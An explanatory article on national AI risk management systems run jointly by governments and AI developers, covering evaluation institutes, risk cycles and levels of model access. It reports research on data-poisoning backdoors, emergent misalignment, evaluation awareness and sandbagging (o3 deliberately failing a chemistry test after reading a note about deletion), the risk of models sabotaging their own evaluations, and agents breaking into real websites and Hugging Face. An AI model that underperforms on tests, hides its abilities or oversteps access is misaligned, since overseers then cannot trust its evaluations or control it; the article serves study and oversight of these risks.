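# National AI risk management systems run jointly by governments and AI companies

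## What a joint risk management system is and who takes part

A joint AI risk management system is a standing arrangement in which a government and the companies that build advanced AI models identify the dangers of those models, judge how serious they are, and decide how to respond. The developer, the company that trains a model and decides on its release, provides the model and the people who made it. The state provides a government evaluator, a public body that tests models, and knowledge about weapons, crime and espionage that companies mostly lack. The work centres on frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. Most of these are large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to produce text and computer code, and that increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

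The oldest joint risk management systems date from 2023. In the United States and the United Kingdom, they depend on agreements that companies are free to leave, while the European Union, South Korea and China have put at least part of the work into law. All these systems aim to find harms a model could cause before they happen, including harms its developer has not noticed.

### Hazard, risk and latent risk

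A hazard is anything that could cause harm. A risk combines estimates of how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. If a wooden ladder has a crack inside one rung, the crack is the hazard. The risk depends on who climbs the ladder and how far they could fall, so it is low if the ladder stays in a locked shed and much higher if roofers use it every day. If paint covers the crack and only light people have used the ladder so far, nobody has any reason to suspect the rung, and the risk is latent.

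In AI, a latent risk is a possible harm that a model already carries but that has not appeared in ordinary use or testing. Suppose a company sells a language model as a programming assistant, and customers use it to debug short pieces of code. If someone gave the model the full source code of a bank's payment system, a set of hacking tools and two days to work, it would find a flaw the bank had never noticed and write a program to exploit it, but nobody has yet done so. The model acquired this ability during training, and it stays hidden until someone sets a task that reveals it.

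One model with abilities of this kind is Mythos, which the American developer Anthropic announced in April 2026. According to the technology news site The Next Web, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Some of the flaws had been in the software for decades and were themselves latent risks. Gold (2026), in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, reported for CNN that Anthropic recognised the ability before a public release and at first gave the model only to selected organisations. An ability that the developer has missed is harder for a joint system to handle.

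*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares two definitions of risk used by standards bodies. ISO 31000, the general risk standard of the International Organization for Standardization, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including positive effects. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines it in terms of the probability and severity of harm to people. The difference matters when companies and governments have to work from one list of risks. A developer's objectives include revenue and a launch date, so a delayed release is a risk under ISO 31000 but not under Guide 51. The paper takes its overall structure from ISO 31000 and gives priority to Guide 51 for the content. A joint system meant to protect the public needs to give Guide 51 the same priority.

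Latent risks are hard to estimate because there is usually no record of past accidents. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, use "uncertainty" only for cases where nobody can reliably estimate a risk's likelihood, its severity or both. For example, people may know that a model helps with certain cyberattack tasks but not know how many more attacks an economy will suffer. They conclude that policymakers should also reduce society's vulnerabilities and limit how far harm can spread, rather than wait for reliable probability estimates. Joint testing can reduce the uncertainty but probably not remove it.

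Chinese documents use some terms that are easy to confuse with latent risk. *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度* (宋, 2026), a report for the business news outlet Yicai, describes an industry standard that a state research institute wrote with 22 universities, institutes and companies. The standard, in force since 1 November 2026, grades risks as severe, high, medium or low and calls any unacceptable risk a *yinhuan*, or "hidden danger", even if a company knows all about it. TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, wrote the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) with research institutes and companies. Its category of risks inherent in AI itself is closer to latent risk. The framework separates these from risks that arise in AI's application and from secondary effects on society.

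### How a model comes into being, and where a check can go

A developer starts by collecting text, code and images, largely from the internet. In pre-training, computers process this material for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the next piece of text well. The resulting model can continue any text but follows instructions poorly. In post-training, the developer rewards useful answers and completed tasks, and trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Staff test the model, management decides whether to release it, and engineers add further safeguards, such as filters on questions and answers, account monitoring and access limits. The developer then either hosts the model on computers it controls, where customers use it over the internet, or lets anyone download the weights. It can switch off a model it hosts, but not copies that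 others have downloaded.

Ziosi and colleagues sort risk-reducing measures into four levels: data, model, system and ecosystem. A developer could leave texts about dangerous viruses out of the training data, train the model to refuse questions about them, or filter such questions before they reach the model. At the ecosystem level, other people act, for instance by repairing software that a model might attack. Tests can accompany measures at each level. Governments have concentrated on pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing a model before its public release, when it already has its abilities and the developer can still change its plans. But a check just before release comes too late to prevent problems during development. In 2026, several AI agents, which are models that act on computers by themselves, caused trouble while their developers were still training or testing them.

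### The risk management cycle and the two sides' shares

Ziosi and colleagues, following ISO 31000, describe the risk management process as a cycle. In planning, an organisation decides what it will examine and how much risk it will accept. It then identifies the sources of risk, the possible events and the controls already in place. Next, it analyses the risks by estimating their consequences and likelihood, evaluates them by comparing those estimates with the limits set during planning, and treats any that exceed the limits. Monitoring, consultation and record-keeping continue throughout, and the findings from monitoring are used in the next round of identification.

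ISO's term "treatment" includes a company insuring itself against lawsuits or deciding to live with a risk, neither of which makes anyone safer. Ziosi and colleagues therefore prefer "mitigation", which they use only for measures that make harm less likely or less severe. "Countermeasure" has the same narrower sense of a step that reduces an identified risk, such as retraining a model or withholding it.

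In 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency within the US Department of Commerce, issued an AI version of the process, *AI RMF 1.0*. It has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping corresponds roughly to identification, measuring to analysis, and managing to treatment, while monitoring is part of both measuring and managing. Governing means assigning responsibilities and setting policy. NIST explains that it applies to all of an organisation's risk management, whereas the other three functions can apply to a particular system at a particular stage of its life. *AI RMF Core* (2023) adds that the actions are not a checklist and need not be taken in order. The framework is voluntary, and NIST is revising it.

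Both documents address a single organisation. In a joint system two organisations share the cycle, and they do not share it evenly.

Planning already involves choosing which harms count. Developers' own safety policies include capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. The American evaluator works from a government list and, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This focus suits a small office with security expertise, but it leaves slower or more diffuse harms, such as those to mental health, mostly to others.

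Governments and companies depend on each other most when identifying risks. Developers frequently give the American evaluators a model with some or all safeguards switched off, so that trained refusals do not hide what the model can do. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026) describes this practice and says that evaluators from across government may take part, some of them in classified settings. A nerve agent expert with a security clearance can ask questions that a company's own tester would not know to ask. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Gold that the government centre lacks the staff and computing power of the large companies, and that the partnerships could give it more resources.

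In the risk analysis, the government evaluator can compare models from different developers. The American centre, for example, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. The developer knows how it trained the model and, after release, how many people use it and for what. Estimating the likelihood of harm requires both kinds of knowledge.

Treating a risk falls largely to the developer, since only the developer can retrain the model, change its filters or hold it back. The American agreements accordingly refer to supporting "voluntary product improvements". The state can act outside the model, by warning banks or repairing its own computer systems, and early access to models helps it do this. Gold reported that OpenAI said in spring 2026 it would open its most advanced models to vetted parts of government to get ahead of AI-enabled threats.

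Monitoring again starts with the company, which holds the usage records. So far, the government has mainly contributed methods. In October 2026, NIST and two other federal agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while a developer trains or tests a model. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* (2026) reports that members of a consortium NIST runs with industry commented on the text. The consortium opened in 2024 with about 200 partners and grew to about 280, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* (2026), which also notes that NIST had not made records of the consortium's meetings or goals public. Without those records, outsiders cannot easily tell which companies influenced which parts of its work.

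### Where the institutes came from

In the United States, this cooperation began in July 2023, when seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the Biden White House that they would test their models internally and externally before release and share information about risks. More companies joined in September. The companies faced no penalty for breaking their promises, and the government had no office at the time that could check whether they kept them.

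The British government announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. President Biden's executive order on AI led to the US AI Safety Institute the same autumn. Japan set up its own institute in February 2024, and South Korea did so in November 2024. The institutes also formed an international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

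The British and American institutes then dropped the word "safety" from their names. In February 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute and put its emphasis on crime and national security. On 3 June 2025 the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* (2025) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time of "censorship and regulations" in the guise of national security. In autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) points out that the order changes the vocabulary but not the range of technologies covered by federal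 law.

The centre's tasks have changed less than its name. The list of tasks that MeriTalk published in June 2025 and the one on NIST's website in November 2026 agree almost word for word. Under both, the same small office is to serve as industry's main point of contact in government, evaluate industry's models, and guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

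| Public body | Founded | Host | Basis of its access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (United Kingdom) | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Agreement |
| CAISI, now CAISSI (United States) | 2023 | NIST, Department of Commerce | Agreement |
| AI Safety Institute (Japan) | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | Agreement |
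| AI Safety Institute (South Korea) | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, under the Ministry of Science and ICT | Agreement for testing; law for developers' reports to the ministry |
| AI Office (European Union) | 2024 | European Commission | Law |
| Cyberspace Administration (China) | 2011, reorganised 2014 | Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | Law |

Government bodies with the same legal standing can differ greatly in resources and influence. The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026), the British institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. Neither institute has regulatory powers, but Transformer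 considers the British one better connected because its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. The American centre had no permanent director in November 2026, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

### Neither self-regulation nor licensing

Under self-regulation, the company sets the limits, runs the tests and draws the conclusions. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published such a policy on 3 December 2026. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) lists its four areas of concern: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company sorts its unreleased models into three risk tiers and has its own procedure for approving a release. Using outside experts is not enough to make this a joint system.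 American developers hire independent firms to test their models, but the Associated Press notes that the developers can limit those firms' access or do without them. The voluntary safety pact that Trump and leading AI companies agreed in September 2026 is also closer to self-regulation, since Trump called for "tremendous self-policing" and his administration has not said how it will monitor the result.

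Under a licensing system, the state decides whether a product can be released. A drug company, for example, may not sell a new medicine until a regulator has approved it, and the company must supply the proof. The American centre cannot require a company to hand over a model, and it cannot delay or forbid a release. The Next Web observes that a company which discovered a dangerous ability could lawfully skip the evaluation and release the model anyway. The European Union goes further by legally requiring developers of general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but they do not need permission before each release.

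A joint system lets the state examine the model and take some part in the search for its risks, without necessarily giving it the final decision. The state may still have other ways to impose a decision. In 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI, which is part of the same department, seems to have tested at least one of the models days before it went offline. Yet Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

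## Why developers may not know the dangers in their own models

Government testing is useful mainly because developers may not know everything their models can do. Makers of most other engineered products understand them better. Engineers who design a car's brakes, for example, choose each part and can explain what it is for. A language model's developer chooses the training material, method and tests, but an automatic process sets the billions of weights that determine how the model behaves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and researchers still understand little of how models work inside.

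### Training teaches more than the developer intends

Many combinations of weights would fit the same training examples about equally well but produce different behaviour on questions the examples did not cover. The developer can measure how well a model fits the examples, but can find out what else it has learned only by testing it on the right questions.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found an extreme case. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. These were 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The fine-tuned model often gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) puts the rate at roughly 20% of responses for GPT-4o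 and about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases like this, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in general.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the insecure code was presented as educational. The change therefore depended on both the flawed code and the context in which the model supplied it, so a reviewer who looked only at the code would have missed part of the cause.

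In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect without any code. They had GPT-4o generate wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned separate copies of the model on it. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice, such as telling people never to see a doctor. This is a problem for developers because people who check training data are more likely to notice absurd advice.

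Emergent misalignment also appeared in reinforcement learning, where the model receives a score for each answer instead of an example to copy. Wang and colleagues deliberately used a grading program that rewarded wrong answers. A developer could reward wrong answers by accident if its grader missed certain mistakes.

These researchers deliberately used bad training data, and ordinary data seems less dangerous. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the model had become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks also did not become broadly malicious, but they deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often. Such a model could give harmless answers to questions about ruling the world and still mislead the staff who check its work.

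Once the researchers knew about the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, it was easy to repair, and 200 good examples removed it completely. Noticing it is harder. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that its strength varied between test questions, so a short test may miss it. Newer models are also affected. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), alignment scores fell after training on insecure code in all four model families examined, including Qwen3.5.

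### Planted faults in the training data

Developers take much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can publish text that plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. This is called data poisoning. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model that would be an enormous amount of text, so the danger seemed to shrink as models grew.

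Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team included researchers from the British AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, so the study is also an example of a government evaluator and a developer jointly looking for a hidden danger. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, including the weights). The largest models processed 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

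The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The team counted the attack as successful if the model wrote normally without the trigger and produced gibberish after it. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

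Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor that an attacker has planted in a developer's model, because the model behaves normally unless it receives a trigger that only the attacker knows.

Gibberish is harmless, and the researchers chose it because they could measure it during pre-training. They also ran smaller experiments with other behaviours. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, they fine-tuned an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse, but only when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. It is uncertain whether 250 documents would be enough for a frontier model, which has far more than 13 billion parameters, or for a more complicated backdoor. Further training on clean data weakened the language-switching backdoor. The researchers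 also put their documents straight into the training set, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters.

### Abilities that appear only with the right method

A tester can also miss an ability by using the model badly. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full capability, and the elicitation gap is the difference between what a test shows and what the model could do with better prompts, better tools, more attempts or further training. *Frontier Lag* (2026) traces the idea to the British institute and to two independent testing organisations, Apollo Research and METR. Apollo had observed that models that fail a task without tools or worked examples in the prompt often succeed with a better set-up. *Frontier Lag* concludes that a claim about a model's abilities is really about one testing configuration if it leaves out the set-up.

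The number of attempts alone can greatly affect whether a tester finds a dangerous ability. Suppose a model writes a working attack on a certain program in 5% of its attempts. A tester who tries once has a 5% chance of seeing it succeed, while a criminal who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success and can easily check which attempt worked. Ziosi and colleagues warn that evaluators may also give a model less computing time and poorer tools than later users will have.

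One example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The critical essay *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* describes a task that measured the speed-up the model could achieve, with a threshold of 100-fold. The model reached 427-fold with an experimental scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools and organises its work. Anthropic associated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work. Because the tests could no longer rule out the level of autonomy in question, Anthropic based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 employees and on qualitative impressions.

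Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends testing models without safeguards that suppress their abilities, because anyone who steals or downloads a model can easily remove its safeguards by fine-tuning. But it gives no rule for when to stop testing. There will always be another way to improve the model's performance, and a technique discovered after release may show that the safeguards were too weak from the start.

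Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that benchmark results often overstate how useful a model is in practice, because real tasks are messier than test questions. So a developer may overestimate how well its model can do office work and still underestimate how well it can hack computers.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Some failures occur without any special method but are so rare that testing can miss them. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer at random once in every million uses. The chance that 100,000 tests will include at least one such answer is 1 − 0.999999^100,000, or about 9.5%, so the developer will probably see none. If customers then use the model 100 million times, the expected number of dangerous answers is 100.

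If a model passes n independent tests in a row, the developer can still say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)^n. For small p, this falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Independent tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Failures this rate would cause in 100 million uses |
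|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 |

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) says that typical test sets contain hundreds to thousands of questions, whereas language models in public use process billions a day.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent random samples of real use, which they are not. Testers may write a thousand questions by varying 20 basic ideas, and if the model handles one variant safely, it will probably handle the others safely. The thousand questions then provide much less information than a thousand unrelated ones. Customers also use the model in ways the testers never tried, such as in other languages, with different documents or in long conversations. Attackers keep changing a prompt that nearly worked rather than choosing prompts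 at random, and once it works, they can share it with thousands of others.

The bias can also help the developer. Red-teamers, people who try to make a model fail, concentrate on dangerous subjects and can find a failure in an afternoon that random sampling would take months to find. A clean red-teaming result may therefore be more reassuring than the 3/n rule implies, but it is hard to calculate how much more.

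Jones and colleagues tried to get more information out of a small test. A question that receives a safe answer once might receive a dangerous one on the thousandth attempt, so they estimated the probability p of a dangerous answer to each question instead of recording a pass or a fail. Most of the risk often lies in the few questions with the highest p. The researchers converted each p into a score, −log(−log p), and found that the highest scores rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. They could then fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to forecast the highest p in a much larger set.

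They tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the set sizes they tried, the method underestimated the risk of the worst question 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. However, the forecasts assume that future questions will resemble the test questions, so they cannot predict a new kind of attack and would be unlikely to find a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of the questions.

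### Models that recognise tests

Even a large and realistic test can mislead if the model behaves differently during tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the measured rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run.

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by looking for statements such as "this appears to be a test" in the reasoning that many models write before they answer. But *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) stresses that recognising a test, stating this and acting on it are different things. A model may recognise a test without saying so, or say so without acting on it. Counting statements therefore gives only a lower bound on recognition, as *Towards Understanding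 Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also notes.

Test results for Opus 4.6 show how misleading it can be to count how often a model says it is being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the British AI Security Institute in which the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A developer that looked only at these disclosures would have thought the model was less aware of being tested than its predecessor.

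In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) searched the activations of six models with publicly available weights, meaning the numbers each model computes as it processes text, for a pattern that separates test questions from ordinary conversations. In all six, they found one that did so clearly better than chance. But when a separate model checked the written answers for signs of evaluation awareness, it found none in at least 93.9% of them, and the internal signal barely correlated with what the models wrote. The signal may partly reflect the style of benchmark questions, which differs from that of everyday chats. It was present before post-training, which suggests that models learn the distinction from their training text without developers intending to teach it.

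Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews the experiments. Apollo and OpenAI found that adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar changes to models with public weights and found small effects at most. When Anthropic suppressed signs of evaluation awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely to misbehave in some cases. The effect seems to depend on the model and the task.

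The most worrying possibility for a safety test is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. O'Brien describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 model found a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. Its reasoning contained all the correct answers, but the answers it submitted earned a failing score. To look for sandbagging in Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another model grade test transcripts and a researcher read the suspicious ones. They found no explicit case, but *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* quotes the company as saying that "sufficiently subtle unverbalized sandbagging could easily go undetected" by such a check.

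Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, declined to give the developer of Opus 4.6 a formal assessment of the model's alignment because the model showed too much awareness that it was being tested. Good behaviour in those tests could not show that the model was safe, though this does not mean it was dangerous.

### A partial view of the model's workings

If behaviour in tests is an unreliable guide, a developer can try to look inside the model. Interpretability research does this by linking patterns in the activations to concepts that people understand. Wang and colleagues used it to investigate emergent misalignment. They divided the activations of GPT-4o into 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after the harmful fine-tuning. One feature corresponded to a toxic persona. When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers, and when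 they weakened it in a misaligned copy, the misalignment subsided. In some cases the feature revealed a problem before ordinary tests did.

This is impressive, but the researchers already knew which behaviour they wanted to explain. They had versions of the model from before and after the fine-tuning, and 44 questions that brought out the behaviour. A developer searching for an unknown danger has no such starting point. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, finds that researchers often assume understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, but have largely not tested this. They also use incompatible measures of success and often don't know whether a simpler method would have worked as well. The review recommends interpretability as one safeguard among several.

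A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is much easier to read, and in the chemistry test it exposed the sandbagging. Its usefulness depends on faithfulness, which means that the text accurately describes how the model reached its answer, and monitorability, which means that a reader can detect what they need to know from the text. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures the two separately. To test faithfulness, a second model reads the reasoning and predicts how the first will answer a slightly altered question. If the reasoning makes the predictions more accurate, it presumably reflects at least part of how the first model reaches its answers. To test monitorability, the researchers change the question in a way that alters the answer, for instance by adding a hint, and check whether a reader can detect that influence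 from the reasoning alone.

Earlier research had shown that a model's written reasoning can be incomplete or an after-the-fact justification. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) adds that even an honest account may be too difficult for the reader. In a computer security experiment, a panel of language models struggled to judge the reasoning even when given the correct answer. Human experts or better tools might have done better, but developers depend on automated readers because no staff could read everything their models write. O'Brien also warns that competition may push developers towards models that reason in long lists of numbers, which nobody can read.

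### Missing expertise, deadlines and incentives

Better tools would solve only part of the problem, because developers also lack some of the outside knowledge needed to judge a model's answers. To judge whether an answer about a pathogen is dangerous, a tester has to know whether the instructions would work, which step amateurs usually get wrong, and what is already in the public literature. Some of this information is classified, and some is known only to a few specialists. In 2025, several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

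An uplift study would provide better evidence. It compares a group of people who attempt a harmful task, or a safe substitute for it, with the model's help to a group who attempt it without. O'Brien notes that these studies take a long time and are hard to fit into the testing period before a release. They are also expensive, and in fields related to national security the studies can be a security risk. A developer that expects a competitor to release a similar model next month therefore has a reason to rely on a quicker test. Developers have also begun to use their models to speed up testing. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 and OpenAI used GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the systems that evaluated those models, and O'Brien points out that a misaligned model could use this kind of access to sabotage its own evaluation.

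Developers also have little incentive to look hard for dangers. Their own policies require additional safeguards when there is evidence that a model has crossed a capability threshold, and these safeguards cost money and may annoy customers or delay the release. A less thorough test is less likely to find such evidence. A company can miss dangers without anyone hiding anything, if managers give the search for them less money and time than the work on new features. Companies also have reasons to keep what they learn to themselves, so one may overlook a problem that another has already found.

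Developers search most carefully for the dangers they have listed themselves. Many companies' policies concentrate on what a model can do, especially with weapons and self-improving AI. Ziosi and colleagues found that these policies cover the tools a model receives and the setting in which people use it less systematically. Maynard, in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, calls dangers outside the companies' priorities "orphan risks". Some of these arise only when customers connect a model to other software, so a developer that tests only its own model cannot see them. Francesca Rossi, who leads AI governance at IBM, says in IBM's *What a new global AI safety report means for enterprise* (2026) that failures now tend to happen between components rather than inside a single model.

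### What developers do know better

Developers can reply that outsiders miss even more, which is often true. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 covers tests of safeguards, honesty, sabotage and evaluation awareness, along with the dangerous capabilities listed in the company's own policy. Anthropic also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage people's work. METR's review of that report (2026) lists the evidence behind Anthropic's conclusion that it had found no dangerous hidden goals: simulated scenarios, interpretability research, monitoring of trial use inside and outside the company, and external tests. An outsider working alone could have produced only a small part of this evidence. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the model could hide such goals from this kind of assessment, a more confident judgement than its warning about subtle sandbagging.

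A developer has the greatest advantage over outside testers when a risk leaves traces in the developer's records. It can compare versions of a model from different stages of training and find the step that introduced an unwanted behavior. It knows how its filters work and which ones customers complain about. If a failure happens once in 10,000 conversations on a service the developer hosts, the developer may see it thousands of times, while an outside tester may never see it.

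Developers have less of an advantage in spotting weapons risks, because they have the transcripts but may not know which sentence in them is dangerous. Once a company has released a model's weights for download, it can no longer see how people use the copies. Backdoors and extremely rare failures are difficult for everyone to find. The developer can run more tests and look inside the model, but it has no better idea than outsiders of what the trigger might be.

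Developers also cause some of the outsiders' ignorance. O'Brien writes that Apollo, METR and the American government centre lack the time and access they need for rigorous testing. They could learn more if they could see a model's activations, its training data and the results of the company's own tests. Ziosi and colleagues cite research in which evaluators who saw only a model's answers missed risks that deeper access would have helped them find.

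## How governments get access to models by agreement

Evaluators who work by agreement see only what the developer agrees to show them. A company may let them question a model through a chat window, or it may let them work in its offices and read its training records. Deeper access lets evaluators find more kinds of risk, but the company has to reveal more secrets and trust more people with a model that could do harm if misused.

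### From a chat window to a desk in the office

The shallowest access is through the public interface, the website or API that every customer uses. Evaluators can use it to find failures that ordinary users or criminals could also cause, and the developer reveals no secrets. But they can't test a model this way until it is released, and its safeguards may hide abilities that someone later unlocks. Evaluators may also need the company's help to avoid being banned, because a tester who asks hundreds of questions about pathogens looks like an attacker. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company turned off its system for banning suspicious accounts while the UK AI Security Institute tested the company's safeguards.

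Early access through an interface offers the same view of a model before its release, when the developer can still change it or hold it back. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about safety, that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints (copies saved during training) as well as the final candidates for launch. Early checkpoints leave more time to act on a finding, but the developer keeps training the model, so the finding may not hold for the released version. The risk to secrecy is modest, in that a leak could reveal a launch date, a new feature or an embarrassing answer.

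A reduced-safeguard model answers questions that the public version refuses. A virologist can use it to test whether the model can give correct instructions for growing a dangerous virus, and therefore what a criminal would gain by getting around the refusals. The main drawback is that a thief with an evaluator's password would have a model that refuses almost nothing, so the company has to trust the evaluator's computer security as well as its staff.

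Outside testing can also cause accidental damage, regardless of the safeguards in place. OpenAI has described a third-party hacking exercise in which the models were supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration mistake left the test environment online. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain, and a model broke into the real website.

The next level of access covers the model's written reasoning and its logs, the records of what it did in training, in tests and in use. Evaluators can search the reasoning for signs that the model recognised a test or deliberately did badly on it. The logs show how often something went wrong before the evaluation began. Companies have reasons to guard both. A competitor could train its own model on a better model's full reasoning, and logs can contain customers' data or reveal training methods.

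An evaluator with a copy of the weights can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, read its activations and attempt a task as many times as the evaluator's computers allow. This is probably the best way to learn what a thief could do with a stolen model. Developers have more reason to refuse this kind of access than any other, because anyone who copies the file has the model for good. Companies can also keep the weights on their own machines and let evaluators run experiments there, which protects the file but lets the company decide which experiments are possible.

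Evaluators get the deepest access by working inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it and speak directly to employees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the finished model is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every running copy of the model. And a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

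Apollo Research's main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. Apollo points out that the problem arose much earlier in development than the final checkpoint, so testing that checkpoint could not have caught it.

Placing evaluators inside a developer exposes more confidential information than other kinds of access, because they can learn how it trains its models and how much computing power it has. Some companies have tried a limited version first. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, the company supplied internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees, but it did not give METR's staff unrestricted access to its systems.

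These kinds of access suit different risks, and deeper access is not always more useful. A virologist testing an early model with reduced safeguards may learn more about biological weapons risks than a programmer working inside the company. But the programmer is much more likely to notice that nobody is monitoring a training run.

### The American agreements

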